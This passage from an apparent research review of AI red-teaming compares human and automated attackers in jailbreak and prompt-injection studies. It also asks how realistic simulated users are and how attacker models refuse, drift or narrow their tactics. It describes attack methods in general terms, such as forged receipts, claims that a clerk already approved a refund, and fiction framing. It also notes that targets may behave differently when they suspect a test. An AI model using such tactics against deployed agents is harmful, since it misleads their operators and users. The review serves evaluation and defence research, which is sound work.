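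In a separate test, the red-teamers tried to recover biological knowledge that researchers had tried to remove from a model. They had no technical training in the subject and struggled to succeed in thirty minutes, so Li and colleagues lifted the time limit and ended the test after 240 hours of work in total. The red-teamers then beat the combined automated attacks by 25.6 points. Li and colleagues warn against treating any of these results as a one-to-one comparison, or as proof that human red teaming is superior.

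They also warn against using automated results to predict human ones. CYGNET had the lowest automated success rate of the four defences, yet people broke it more often than they broke RR.

### A crowd against a search program

*The Attacker Moves Second* compares human attackers with an automated one in a setting where neither can converse with the target. In an online contest, over 500 participants tried to take control of AI agents through prompt injection. Each submission was a single hostile text for the agent to read, although participants could revise it and submit again. The organisers deducted points for length and paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, so participants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked. Real attackers would rarely have that reason.

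The automated attacker was a search program that used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, guided by comments and scores from another model, for up to 800 queries per scenario. The program and the human attackers attempted the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, target model and defence. The program succeeded on 69% of them, while the people collectively succeeded on all 29 with fewer queries.

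The collective human result counts a scenario as a success if even one participant succeeded, and up to several hundred people attempted each scenario. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. So the program was roughly as good as one very committed participant and much worse than all the participants combined.

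Even the comparison with individuals is not like for like, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the program had only one run per scenario. Its results varied a lot between runs, so restarting would probably have helped. We expect that a second independent run would raise its success rate from 69% to at most 90%.

### How tries and people add up

An attack with a 2% chance of success per independent try has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a 64% chance in fifty. The same calculation applies when the tries come from different people. If each of 100 contestants has a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is over 99%. Compared with that figure, a program that succeeds 60% of the time would seem worse than people, although it is twelve times as likely to succeed as any one contestant.

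Whether to pool human attackers' results depends on the threat. If the kettle shop wants to know what one dishonest customer could do, it should compare one person with one run of the program and allow both a similar number of messages. If it fears that someone will discover a trick and post it online, it should compare a group of people with many runs of the program, because everyone else can copy a single success.

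The shop would still have to choose whether to set the budget in queries, time or money. A program can send hundreds of messages in the several minutes a person may spend thinking about one, so an equal time limit would allow the program many more queries, while an equal query limit would allow people much more time. Equal spending would also favour the program, since human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, according to Li and colleagues.

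Taking the number of queries into account has not produced consistent results either. In the prompt injection contest, people needed fewer queries than the program. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave their program and human experts the same query budget against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The program found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities and the experts found 12. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score counted findings and the researchers designed the program to cover all six of the study's categories of failure without repeating itself. Different experts might also have found many more than 12.

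### When people automate their own attacks

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found that automated attacks were more successful than manual ones. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems, for example by making a chatbot reveal a secret. Users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though on some of these only one or two people had used it.

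The automated attackers in this study were people running scripts. The researchers inferred who was using a script by looking at the number and timing of requests, training a classifier on such features, and having two language models examine the likely cases. They put a user in the automated group for a challenge if the user automated any part of the work on it. Of the 347 cases in that group, 187 also included manual work, and these succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones.

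The number of requests helped determine whether a session was labeled automated or manual. At the first stage, sessions with more than 1,000 requests counted as automated and those with ten or fewer counted as manual. This makes it hard to separate persistence from automation in these data.

The automated group also averaged far more attempts than the manual group (472.5 versus 8.0). Mulla and colleagues describe these as averages per session, but they would then add up to far more than the total of 214,271 attempts. They fit that total almost exactly if they are averages for each user on each challenge. On that reading, the automated group made about 680 attempts for every challenge it solved, and the manual group made about 17.

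By that measure, manual attempts were about forty times as productive. The comparison is biased against automation, because people are more likely to write a script for a challenge they have already failed. There is also a bias in the other direction, since people who can write scripts may be more skilled attackers in general. The study is good evidence that hundreds of extra attempts help, but it can't show that a program is better than a person at choosing what to try next.

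In the same data, small chances of success added up over repeated attempts. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. They averaged about 32 attempts per challenge, and 32 independent attempts with a 1.97% chance each would succeed at least once 47% of the time. The two figures are close partly by luck, because most users made far fewer attempts than the average, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest.

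Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *AIRTBench*, had twelve language models attempt 70 challenges from the same website without human help. Each model had about ten runs of up to 100 steps at each challenge. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges at least once but succeeded in 46.9% of its runs, so its rank against people would depend on whether we count one run per challenge or all ten.

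The models also failed on different challenges from people. On one challenge, 99 of 444 people succeeded but none of the models did. On another, only four of 69 people succeeded, but three of the models each solved it in one run out of ten. Dawson and colleagues emphasise speed, because models often needed minutes where people took hours or days. But the human times probably include breaks, as they do in the study by Mulla and colleagues, which measured the time from a user's first attempt to the successful one.

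### Trained attackers in 2026

A more recent comparison starts from another prompt injection contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the contest, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 3.2% succeeded. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants neither ran out of ideas nor became much more efficient.

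Wallace and colleagues ran automated attackers in the same scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it. It did better when it could test its attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, did better still. OpenAI reports in its announcement of GPT-Red that the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

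The 71-point gap is strong evidence that a machine can now beat the typical human entry in such a contest, but it doesn't show that GPT-Red would beat all the contestants together. The technical paper describes the measure as an average attack success rate, so the 13% seems to refer to individual human attacks, not to the combined result of all 464 people.

The pooled figure would probably be much higher, judging by the contest's data. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from successful human attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. It contains 2,679 attacks, so people must have succeeded in at least 298 of the 533 combinations, or 56%. The 56% covers all 13 models, however, and GPT-5.1 may have been harder to break than most.

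People in the contest could also test their attacks. They made about four attempts for every one they submitted for judging, but a program can test far more versions. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

OpenAI also replayed the human attacks against GPT-5.6, which it had trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks. None of the human attacks worked, while GPT-Red succeeded in just under 4% of its live attempts. The human attackers couldn't adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6, so the gap may be due as much to the attacks being old as to people having written them.

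Each of these attacks is a single hostile text. GPT-Red has had less training in multi-turn attacks, so it may not outperform people in a conversation with the refund bot.

### Are extra turns just extra tries?

An attacker with five turns has five chances to get a harmful reply, so it may succeed more often than an attacker with one, even if the conversation itself doesn't help. For a similar reason, Zhang and colleagues gave the multi-turn attacks they compared equal budgets.

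*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% of the time with one. It attributes the difference to gradual steering and to the target's safeguards weakening as the conversation goes on. But if each of five independent tries had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. Retrying alone could therefore explain the entire gain, unless some requests were much harder than others.

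A fair test would give single-message and multi-turn attackers the same number of calls to the target. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) does roughly this. Its multi-turn attackers get one conversation of up to five turns. PAIR, which revises a single message after each reply, gets five queries, but the target never sees the earlier attempts.

Some experiments support the repeated-tries argument, or at least show that a conversation is often unnecessary. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained an attacker model in two ways, with up to three turns or with a single message and a higher length limit. On the hardest tasks, its success rate peaked at 77.4% with several turns and 73.1% with one. The single-message attacker hardly used the extra length, and its prompts ended up about 70 tokens long, or roughly 50 words.

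*M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages, which worked about as well as the original conversations, and better on many models. A jailbreak therefore doesn't have to be spread over several turns to work. But the people or programs that wrote the original conversations may have needed the target's replies to work out what to ask.

Learning from replies seems to help an attacker beyond the benefit of extra tries. Wallace and colleagues had the same attacker model either make independent attempts or see the result of each attempt before writing the next, with an equal number of queries each way. The attacker succeeded more often when it saw the results, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

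*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a system for attacking AI agents, shows a similar pattern in tests on customer-management software. Its attacker succeeded about 37% of the time in the first round and over 85% of the time within three rounds. Three independent tries, each with a 37% chance of success, would succeed at most about 75% of the time, so the attacker probably benefited from the earlier rounds. Its success rate was close to 100% after ten rounds, but ten independent tries could have done almost as well.

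Attackers can learn in this way even if the target forgets every attempt. The clearest sign that the conversation itself can matter comes from *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that authorise payments. Of the seven types of attack it reports on, those based on forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. If each turn were only a repeated try, conversations would have to run to over a hundred turns to produce that increase.

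The other six types hardly benefited from multiple turns. Together they succeeded 9 times in about 36,000 single-turn attempts and 18 times in about 34,000 multi-turn ones. Across all seven types, multi-turn attacks look about fourteen times as successful, but nearly all of that advantage comes from one technique in one cluster of sessions.

*MultiBreak* (2026) offers broader evidence that conversations help attackers, finding that success rises with the number of turns even when each request gets only one attempt. But each attempt is an entire conversation, so a longer one still gives the attacker more messages. The single-turn attacks also came from a different method, which may have been weaker for other reasons.

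Extra tries could therefore explain all of the gain in *AutoAdv*, but they can't explain the forged receipts. They are also a poor explanation for the human lead in 2024, because programs such as GCG could test far more messages than the people did.

### The same success rate from different behaviour

People and machines could be attacking in very different ways even if a study matched their budgets and found that they succeeded equally often. On one Crucible challenge, 51% of manual attackers and 50% of automated ones succeeded, but the successful manual attackers took an average of 71.7 hours from first attempt to last, including breaks, while the successful automated ones took 3.7 hours. Only about 13 people used automation on that challenge, so the similar success rates may be due to chance.

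On another challenge, a script succeeded on its 614th attempt. Mulla and colleagues think someone working by hand would probably have abandoned that approach after dozens of failures. A success rate counts the script's eventual success but doesn't show how many attempts it took.

GPT-5.5's untested attacks were about as successful as people's on average, but that average doesn't show whether the two succeeded in the same scenarios. Li and colleagues found that some categories of request, such as harassment and bullying, were harder for automated attacks than for people.

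These differences matter when a developer tries to fix a problem. Suppose that customers and an attacker model each get a forbidden refund from the kettle shop's bot in 10% of conversations. The customers complain until the bot gives in, while the attacker model claims that a clerk has already approved the refund. The shop then has the bot check every claimed approval against its records. The attacker model's success rate falls to zero, but the customers' rate stays at 10%. Because the shop tests only with the attacker model, it concludes that it has solved the problem.

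## Do simulated users react to replies as real users do?

No published study seems to have tested whether simulated attackers react to a target's replies as human attackers do. A direct test would give an attacker model the start of a real hostile conversation and compare its next message with the one the human attacker wrote. The closest work is *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), which trained a model on the 38,961 human attacks from Ganguli and colleagues to write the red-teamer's side of a conversation. It reports how safe the targets' replies were at each turn and how often they flipped from safe to unsafe. Neither figure measures whether the model writes what a red-teamer would have written next.

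Researchers have compared simulated and real reactions for ordinary users, because public logs contain many of their real next messages. The results are also relevant to simulated attackers, which are the same kind of model doing nearly the same job with added attack instructions. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, the attacker model receives the target's last reply, a type of attack and the phase the attack has reached, and writes the next message as a given character.

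### When the chatbot disagrees

Xindi Huang's *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* looks most closely at response sensitivity. It compares real and simulated users' next messages in WildChat conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed a position that the user had stated as their own. The main simulator was Luna 6, a GPT model. Another GPT model, Sol 6.1, judged every message without being told whether a person or a simulator had written it. A message counted as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position.

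Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Luna, the simulator, pushed back 27.1% of the time after both, so it argued too often overall, and challenging it made no difference. The gap *D*, Luna's increase in pushback from endorsement to challenge minus the real users' increase, was −0.12 (95% interval −0.17 to −0.08).

Whether the assistant was right did make a difference. A model judged whether each challenge was correct, and whether each position the assistant had endorsed was correct. The table shows how often people and Luna pushed back.

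| | Correct challenge | Incorrect challenge | Correct endorsement | Incorrect endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 19.3% | 23.8% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Luna 6 | 21.1% | 48.8% | 16.2% | 58.1% |

When the assistant was right, Luna pushed back somewhat more after challenges than after endorsements, as people do, but it did the opposite when the assistant was wrong. These differences largely cancelled out, so Luna's overall pushback rate was 27.1% after both.

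When the assistant wrongly endorses a user's claim, the simulator is playing the person who made the mistake. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the event horizon. The real user repeated the argument, whereas the simulator, Luna, explained why it was wrong. The study suggests that Luna reacts like an expert checking facts rather than someone defending a position.

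The size of the main gap depends on how some messages are classified. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages said the assistant had misread the request, compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. The study labels such messages as repair, not pushback. But another model classified about half of the 40 it was given as insisting on the request in other words. Counting 30% to 50% of the repairs as pushback shrinks *D* to between −0.08 and −0.05, and counting all of them removes the gap.

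Four other simulators came closer to the human pattern, though three of them pushed back far too often. Each pair of figures in this table gives the pushback rate after a challenge, then the rate after an endorsement.

| Simulator | Simulated users | Real users, same conversations | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 27.1% / 27.1% | 20.5% / 8.2% | −0.12 |
| Sol 6.1 | 33.8% / 25.6% | 19.7% / 7.9% | −0.04 |
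| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% / 7.1% | 21.2% / 9.4% | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% / 33.0% | 21.4% / 9.4% | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% / 23.6% | 21.2% / 9.4% | +0.08 |

Sonnet changed its behaviour about as much as real users did, but argued more than twice as often. Haiku argued less than real users. Each Claude model took part in only about 200 conversations, too few to tell Haiku apart from either Luna or real users.

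None of the simulators changed the subject, which 6% to 10% of real users did. The prompt probably encouraged the simulators to stay on topic, but in a chat example from *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), every model also kept discussing the previous reply when the real user changed the subject.

The pushback study has several weaknesses. All its real conversations come from WildChat, and the challenges it selected are unusually clear. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8% to 10% of users pushed back. The study also used different procedures to select challenges and endorsements, so the two groups may differ in topic or length. In the largest batch from a single procedure, the gap was −0.08.

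Models also made all the labels, and the judge, Sol 6.1, belongs to the same family as Luna. A second judge, Opus 5.5, found a gap in the same direction on 100 conversations, but Sonnet 5.5 found almost none (+0.02). The correctness analysis was not part of the original plan, and the models that judged correctness agreed only moderately. Opus judged 144 challenges, and under its labels real users pushed back against about 14% of the correct ones and 27% of the incorrect ones. People may therefore care more about correctness than the main figures indicate. Luna's rate also roughly doubled under these labels, from 25% for correct challenges to 50% for incorrect ones, so the finding that Luna is sensitive to correctness looks fairly solid.

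### Too much criticism or too little

A different model made the opposite error. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, compared real and simulated messages at 9,484 points in WildChat conversations and recorded whether each message criticised the assistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with instructions to respond like a real user, criticised the assistant in 65% of the places where the person had done so, and nowhere else. That works out at about 24% of all its messages, compared with 37% for people. (The researchers deliberately included many conversations with criticism. In the larger collection they drew on, the share was 14%.)

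The direction of the error also depends on the model here. Qwen2.5 14B, a smaller and older model, criticised the assistant in 73% of the cases where the real user did, but only 38% of its criticisms matched a real one. By the same calculation, it must have criticised the assistant about 70% of the time.

Gemini's perfect record in the other 6,000 or so places is suspicious, given how poorly people predict one another's next messages. Gemini labelled the real messages, played the user and judged the simulated messages, so the whole comparison depends on what one model classifies as criticism. The result is reasonable evidence that a prompted simulator can complain too little, but the exact figures are less reliable.

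### People playing customers

Zhou and colleagues had people and simulators play airline and retail customers. They could see how small differences add up over a whole conversation, whereas studies that compare only the next message capture a single reaction. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o.

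In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those, got an authentication error and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, added that it didn't have the order number and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised, asked for help and approved a different change in the meantime.

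Such examples suggest that simulated users make tasks easier for the agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulation creates an "easy mode". However, they measure reactions to errors only indirectly, by counting emotional or accusing words and changes of approach across all of a user's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. These counts show that simulated customers accuse less and switch approach more than real customers, but not how either group responds to a particular error.

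Outside the GPT series, more capable models did not reliably play customers more realistically. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and fast model, scored 74.7 out of 100 for realism, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0. Even within the GPT series the differences were small. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, and the much stronger GPT-5.1 scored 73.5. Developers have since replaced most of these models, but testers still have no good reason to assume that the newest model will play a customer best.

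The choice of simulator also changes the agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The exact gap is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs and Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training. Attack tests have the same problem on a larger scale. In Security Arena, the best attacker model succeeded about three times as often as the worst against the same targets.

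Seshadri and colleagues found more mixed evidence on whether simulation is too easy. They chose 18 tasks spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, so the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%. The agent succeeded about as often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) as with simulated customers, but much less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). On the hardest tasks, the agent did worse with simulated customers than with people, so simulation was not always easier.

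Some of the failures with people may also come from the study's set-up. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the human failures and 40% of the simulated ones. Participants reading someone else's shopping problem off a screen can easily mix up the details. Real customers also make mistakes, but they usually know what they bought. If misread instructions caused many of the failures, the gap between people and simulators partly reflects how carefully each follows a script.

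The studies also disagree about length. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and human customers used similar numbers of turns and words per turn, but differed in content, such as politeness and how often they asked questions. Averages can hide a difference like the one Zhou and colleagues found, because a person who alternates between messages of two and thirty words has the same average as a simulator that always writes sixteen.

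### Customers who lose interest

Participants who play customers have no reason to change their minds about wanting the product. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used real conversations between an AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service and 2,790 parents looking for partners for their adult children. The parents were deciding whether to spend their own money, and 793 of them paid.

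Chen took 374 of these conversations and stopped each one at up to three places. A Claude model received the conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message. A model then rated how close to buying the parent seemed in each real and simulated message, on a five-level scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding). On average, the simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for parents who eventually bought, and 0.40 points higher for parents who did not.

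Simulated non-buyers were less reluctant and more interested than real ones. Resistance appeared in 25.1% of real messages but only 13.5% of simulated ones, while the share that showed the parent weighing up a purchase was 21.9% in real messages and 40.1% in simulated ones. For example, where one real parent answered "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. The share of parents about to buy was the same in both, at 4.3%.

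Simulated parents differed most from real ones after the sales agent made a pitch. At that point, 75% of simulated parents were considering a purchase, compared with 45% of real parents. After a neutral question, the figures were 4.7% and 3.5%. A company that tested its sales tactics on these simulated parents would conclude that pitching works much better than it does.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. This moved the average error from +0.24 steps to −0.04, but the gap between the two groups hardly changed. Non-buyers were now 0.10 steps too close to buying and buyers 0.19 steps too far from it. Chen concludes that the simulator learned to show disinterest but not which users should show it.

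That conclusion rests on too high a standard for a simulator. Two parents may have sent identical messages so far, when one is about to write "busy" and the other is about to ask the price. A simulator that sees only the messages can't tell them apart. If it wrote each reply half the time, it would match the population exactly but look too eager for the first parent and too reluctant for the second. The customer also knows whether they want to buy, so the simulator does lack information, contrary to Chen's argument that it lacks none because it reads the same conversation. Some gap between buyers and non-buyers would therefore remain even with an excellent simulator. The original average error of +0.24 is better evidence of a flaw, and the instruction nearly removed that error.

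Every comparison in the study is made at a point where the real customer wrote another message, so despite its title, the study doesn't measure walking away. The evidence on departures is more limited. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* reports that real users leave more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, and that simulators rarely leave.

### From customers to attackers

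Across these studies, simulated users tend to stay longer and know more than real users do. Most also cooperate too readily, and *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* found that they cause less friction. This depends on what counts as cooperation, though, since Luna argued about facts more than people do but still seldom left. None of these studies looked at hostile users, so how much the findings apply to attackers is a matter of judgement.

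Simulated attackers very probably stay in conversations too long, as other simulated users do. A prompt to attack gives the model a goal to keep pursuing, and the standard attack programs run until they succeed or exhaust their budget anyway.

Simulated users' excess knowledge probably carries over to simulated attackers, because an instruction to misbehave doesn't remove any of a model's knowledge. Someone who asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions may be unable to tell whether the answer is right, and may accept a useless one. An attacker model could detect the missing step and request it. Luna's tendency to argue most when the assistant is wrong may matter less in an attack. Most of the refusals that interest a safety tester are justified, and Luna pushed back after correct challenges about as often as people did.

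Simulated users are too cooperative, and this is the error that a prompt to attack is most likely to reverse. A model told to get a refund for a four-month-old kettle won't accept the first refusal out of politeness, and it may hide or invent details that a simulated customer would volunteer. It could easily become more determined than almost any real customer. It may still write in complete, polite sentences, though, even when it lies.

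It seems easier to change how often a model pushes back than when it does so. In the pushback study, Luna's pushback rate fell to about 24%, slightly nearer the human level, when it was shown three real users' reactions to similar replies. But it still pushed back equally often whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user. Another prompt told Luna to use only the knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. With that prompt, the difference between its pushback rates after challenges and endorsements was 0.12, close to the 0.10 for people in the same sample. However, the prompt named the cue that the study was measuring, so Luna may just have followed instructions.

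Attack instructions also specify which replies the attacker should react to. The attacker in *BLINDSPOT* is designed to be able to change its framing when the target refuses or asks for clarification or authorisation. An attacker model that did this after every refusal would react to refusals more often than people do. In the logs Kireyev studied, only about a fifth of the users who wrote again after a refusal turned to jailbreak tactics, manipulation or threats. A simulated attacker may therefore react too strongly to a refusal even if the same model, playing an ordinary user, reacts too weakly to disagreement.

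Existing data would allow a direct test. In about 3,000 of the refused conversations in Kireyev's data, the user sent another message, and an attacker model could write its own version of each one. Researchers would have to infer the user's goal from the conversation and include the much larger number of people who left. A controlled experiment could borrow its design from *ConvApparel* (2026), a collection of 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with the help of a good AI agent or a deliberately bad one. The bad agent made people more frustrated, and researchers can check whether a simulator responds to it in the same way. An experiment with attackers could compare a target that refuses curtly with one that explains its refusal.

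## How do attacker models depart from human behaviour, and do target models notice?

An attacker model's job conflicts with its safety training, which causes failings that a simulated shopper lacks. It may refuse to attack, drift from its goal during a long conversation, or settle on a few tactics that happen to work. It also tends to do what its instructions describe, so whoever writes them influences the results. If the attacker seems artificial, the target may identify the conversation as a likely test and behave differently than it would with a real user.

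### Attackers that refuse

Models with safety training often decline to write attacks, even for a test. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests in preliminary experiments. Owiredu-Ashley therefore trained a large Llama model on about 10,700 adversarial examples to act as the attacker. It pursued the same five goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, in one conversation of up to ten rounds per goal.

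The trained attacker still refused three times, always when the target was Gemini and the goal was malicious code. The wording of Gemini's refusals may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training, but Owiredu-Ashley did not test this explanation.

When the attacker refuses, the system uses up a round without sending anything to the target, which makes the target look more resistant than it is. In *ADVERSA*, refusals used up three rounds, only about 7% of the 41 that the paper's averages imply for Gemini's five conversations. The paper instead describes the loss as three of Gemini's ten possible attack turns. In the medical tests by Sheoran and Hao, a Claude attacker declined to write more than half of the final messages.

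An attacker model's refusals probably weaken a test most when they cluster on the most dangerous requests, as we would expect from safety training. The target then faces the least pressure on the requests where a failure would matter most. Human attackers also give up, but someone who wants malicious code is unlikely to stop because it is harmful.

The usual remedies for an attacker model's refusals also change how it behaves. Feffer and colleagues, for example, had to turn off their attacker model's step-by-step reasoning because the model refused to write attacks with it on. Turning it off stopped the refusals but may have made the model worse at planning.

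Four of the 15 conversations in *ADVERSA*, a small pilot, ended in a successful attack. The 95% interval around this 27% success rate runs from about 8% to 55%, so the results can't be used to rank the three targets. Three of the four successes came in the first round, before persistence could matter. The attacker succeeded in only one of the 12 conversations that went further, when it changed its justification for a request that GPT-5.2 had just refused.

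### Attackers that lose the goal

Before the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley ran the same attacker for up to thirty rounds. After about round 15, the attacker gradually dropped its goal and took on the target's helpful tone, a change *ADVERSA* calls attacker drift. By rounds 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its "thoughtful insights" and no longer asking for anything harmful.

The suggested cause is that the attacker was trained only on single messages. As a conversation gets longer, the target's polite prose makes up more of what the attacker reads, and the attacker starts to write the same way. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the paper doesn't report how many conversations drifted. For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten rounds and told the attacker not to compliment or imitate the target. Drift had appeared only after about 15 rounds, so the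 shorter limit alone might have prevented it, and we can't tell whether the instruction helped.

People also change the subject. In the logs that Kireyev studied, about 10% of the users who wrote again after a refusal started a new topic. But Zeng and colleagues found that people's insults, threats and profanity became more common as conversations went on, whereas a drifting attacker model becomes more polite.

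Attacker drift can make a target seem to grow more resistant. In the unsuccessful conversations in *ADVERSA*, the targets' replies varied at first and settled into refusals by rounds 6 to 10. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the targets had noticed the hostile intent and become more resistant. An attacker whose messages were becoming less adversarial could produce the same pattern, because the judges score only the harmful content of each reply, and a friendly answer to a friendly message gets the lowest score. To separate the two explanations, a tester would also have to score whether each of the attacker's messages still pursued the goal.

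### Attackers that repeat what works

An attacker trained on its own successes may stop trying other kinds of attack. An attacker DeepMind trained in 2022 ended up using the word "invisible" in 78% of its questions. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked this kind of narrowing during training.

A mid-sized Qwen model attacked a small Phi model over 12 rounds of training. In each round, the attacker trained twice, rewarded only for successful attacks, and then the defender trained to refuse those attacks. Every attack was a single message, so the rounds are not conversation turns.

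After each of its training sessions, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it had not trained on. Software then measured *d*, the average difference in content between attacks on the same request. The share of the original spread that the attacker had kept is

retention = Σ *d*(trained attacker) / Σ *d*(untrained attacker),

where both sums run over the requests. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as varied as before training. The table shows the three runs after round 12. Success is the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt worked against the original, untrained defender.

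| Run | Spread retained | Spread retained, attacks of similar length | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 71% | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 61% | 68% | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 63% | 72% | 0% | 77% |

The attackers lost 37% to 39% of their variety while becoming far more successful. Anyone who looked only at the success rate would have missed this loss. Near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% of attacks to between 13% and 21%, so most attacks were still distinct texts.

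Some of the loss comes from attacks getting longer. The software rated longer attacks as more alike even before training, and in two of the runs the attacks roughly doubled in length. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the loss to between 28% and 32%, with wide margins of error.

It is unclear whether the contest between the two models caused the drop in variety, because Tava did not run a comparison in which the defender stayed fixed or the attacker was rewarded for variety. Tava also decided to stop after interim results had fallen below the study's threshold, which can make a finding look firmer than it is. In two of the runs, variety first rose to 41% and 66% above its starting level, so an experiment that stopped after a couple of training sessions could have reported the opposite result.

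The attackers' tactics changed too. Early in training, 14% of successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, and by the end 63% did. Requests for the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%. The final share of fiction and hypotheticals differed between runs, at 79% of one attacker's successes and 32% of another's.

Claims of official permission or professional credentials never made up more than 3% of Tava's successful attacks, whereas Cisco Talos found that real attackers mostly told the model they had permission. The comparison is rough because software assigned Tava's labels, which cover only attacks that worked. The small Phi model may have ignored such claims. Training on success can then make an attacker less realistic, because it removes tactics that fail even if people often use them.

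People are repetitive too. Many paste in the same jailbreak text, and a customer of the kettle shop may know only one way to complain. But a thousand conversations with one trained attacker might lack the variety of habits that a thousand customers would bring.

### Attackers that follow their briefing

Unlike customers who try to cheat a refund bot, human red-teamers and attacker models receive instructions, though of different kinds. In the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, instructions for people typically open with an objective. They may also suggest topics or tactics, and often set limits, such as a ban on destructive actions. Instructions for models typically assign a role, such as an expert red-teamer, and often add that no ethical constraints apply. They also tend to specify the output format, and some include complete examples of successful attacks.

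Feedback also differs, since people usually leave evaluation until after the attack, while many automated systems give the attacker a score after each attempt. Some of the differences between human and simulated attackers may therefore come from the briefing, since a person told to avoid causing damage would probably attack differently from a model told it has no ethics, even if they were otherwise alike.

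Feffer and colleagues tested wording by having a model rewrite the instructions from five human exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. One attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with PAIR, and the researchers tried them on five open models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. The table shows the share that succeeded.

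| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of harm | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The instructions ranged from naming only a broad category, such as physical harm, at the lowest level of detail to naming one specific harm, such as making a particular poison, at the highest. The partial recovery at the highest level came entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more detailed. Naming a notorious poison may trigger a refusal that a vaguer request avoids. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, success on physical harm fell from 13.9% at the lowest level to about 5% at the other two.

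Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it learned in training, long ones give it useful material, and medium-length ones restrict it without helping much. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results. They also suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, whereas a definition may prompt it to refuse.

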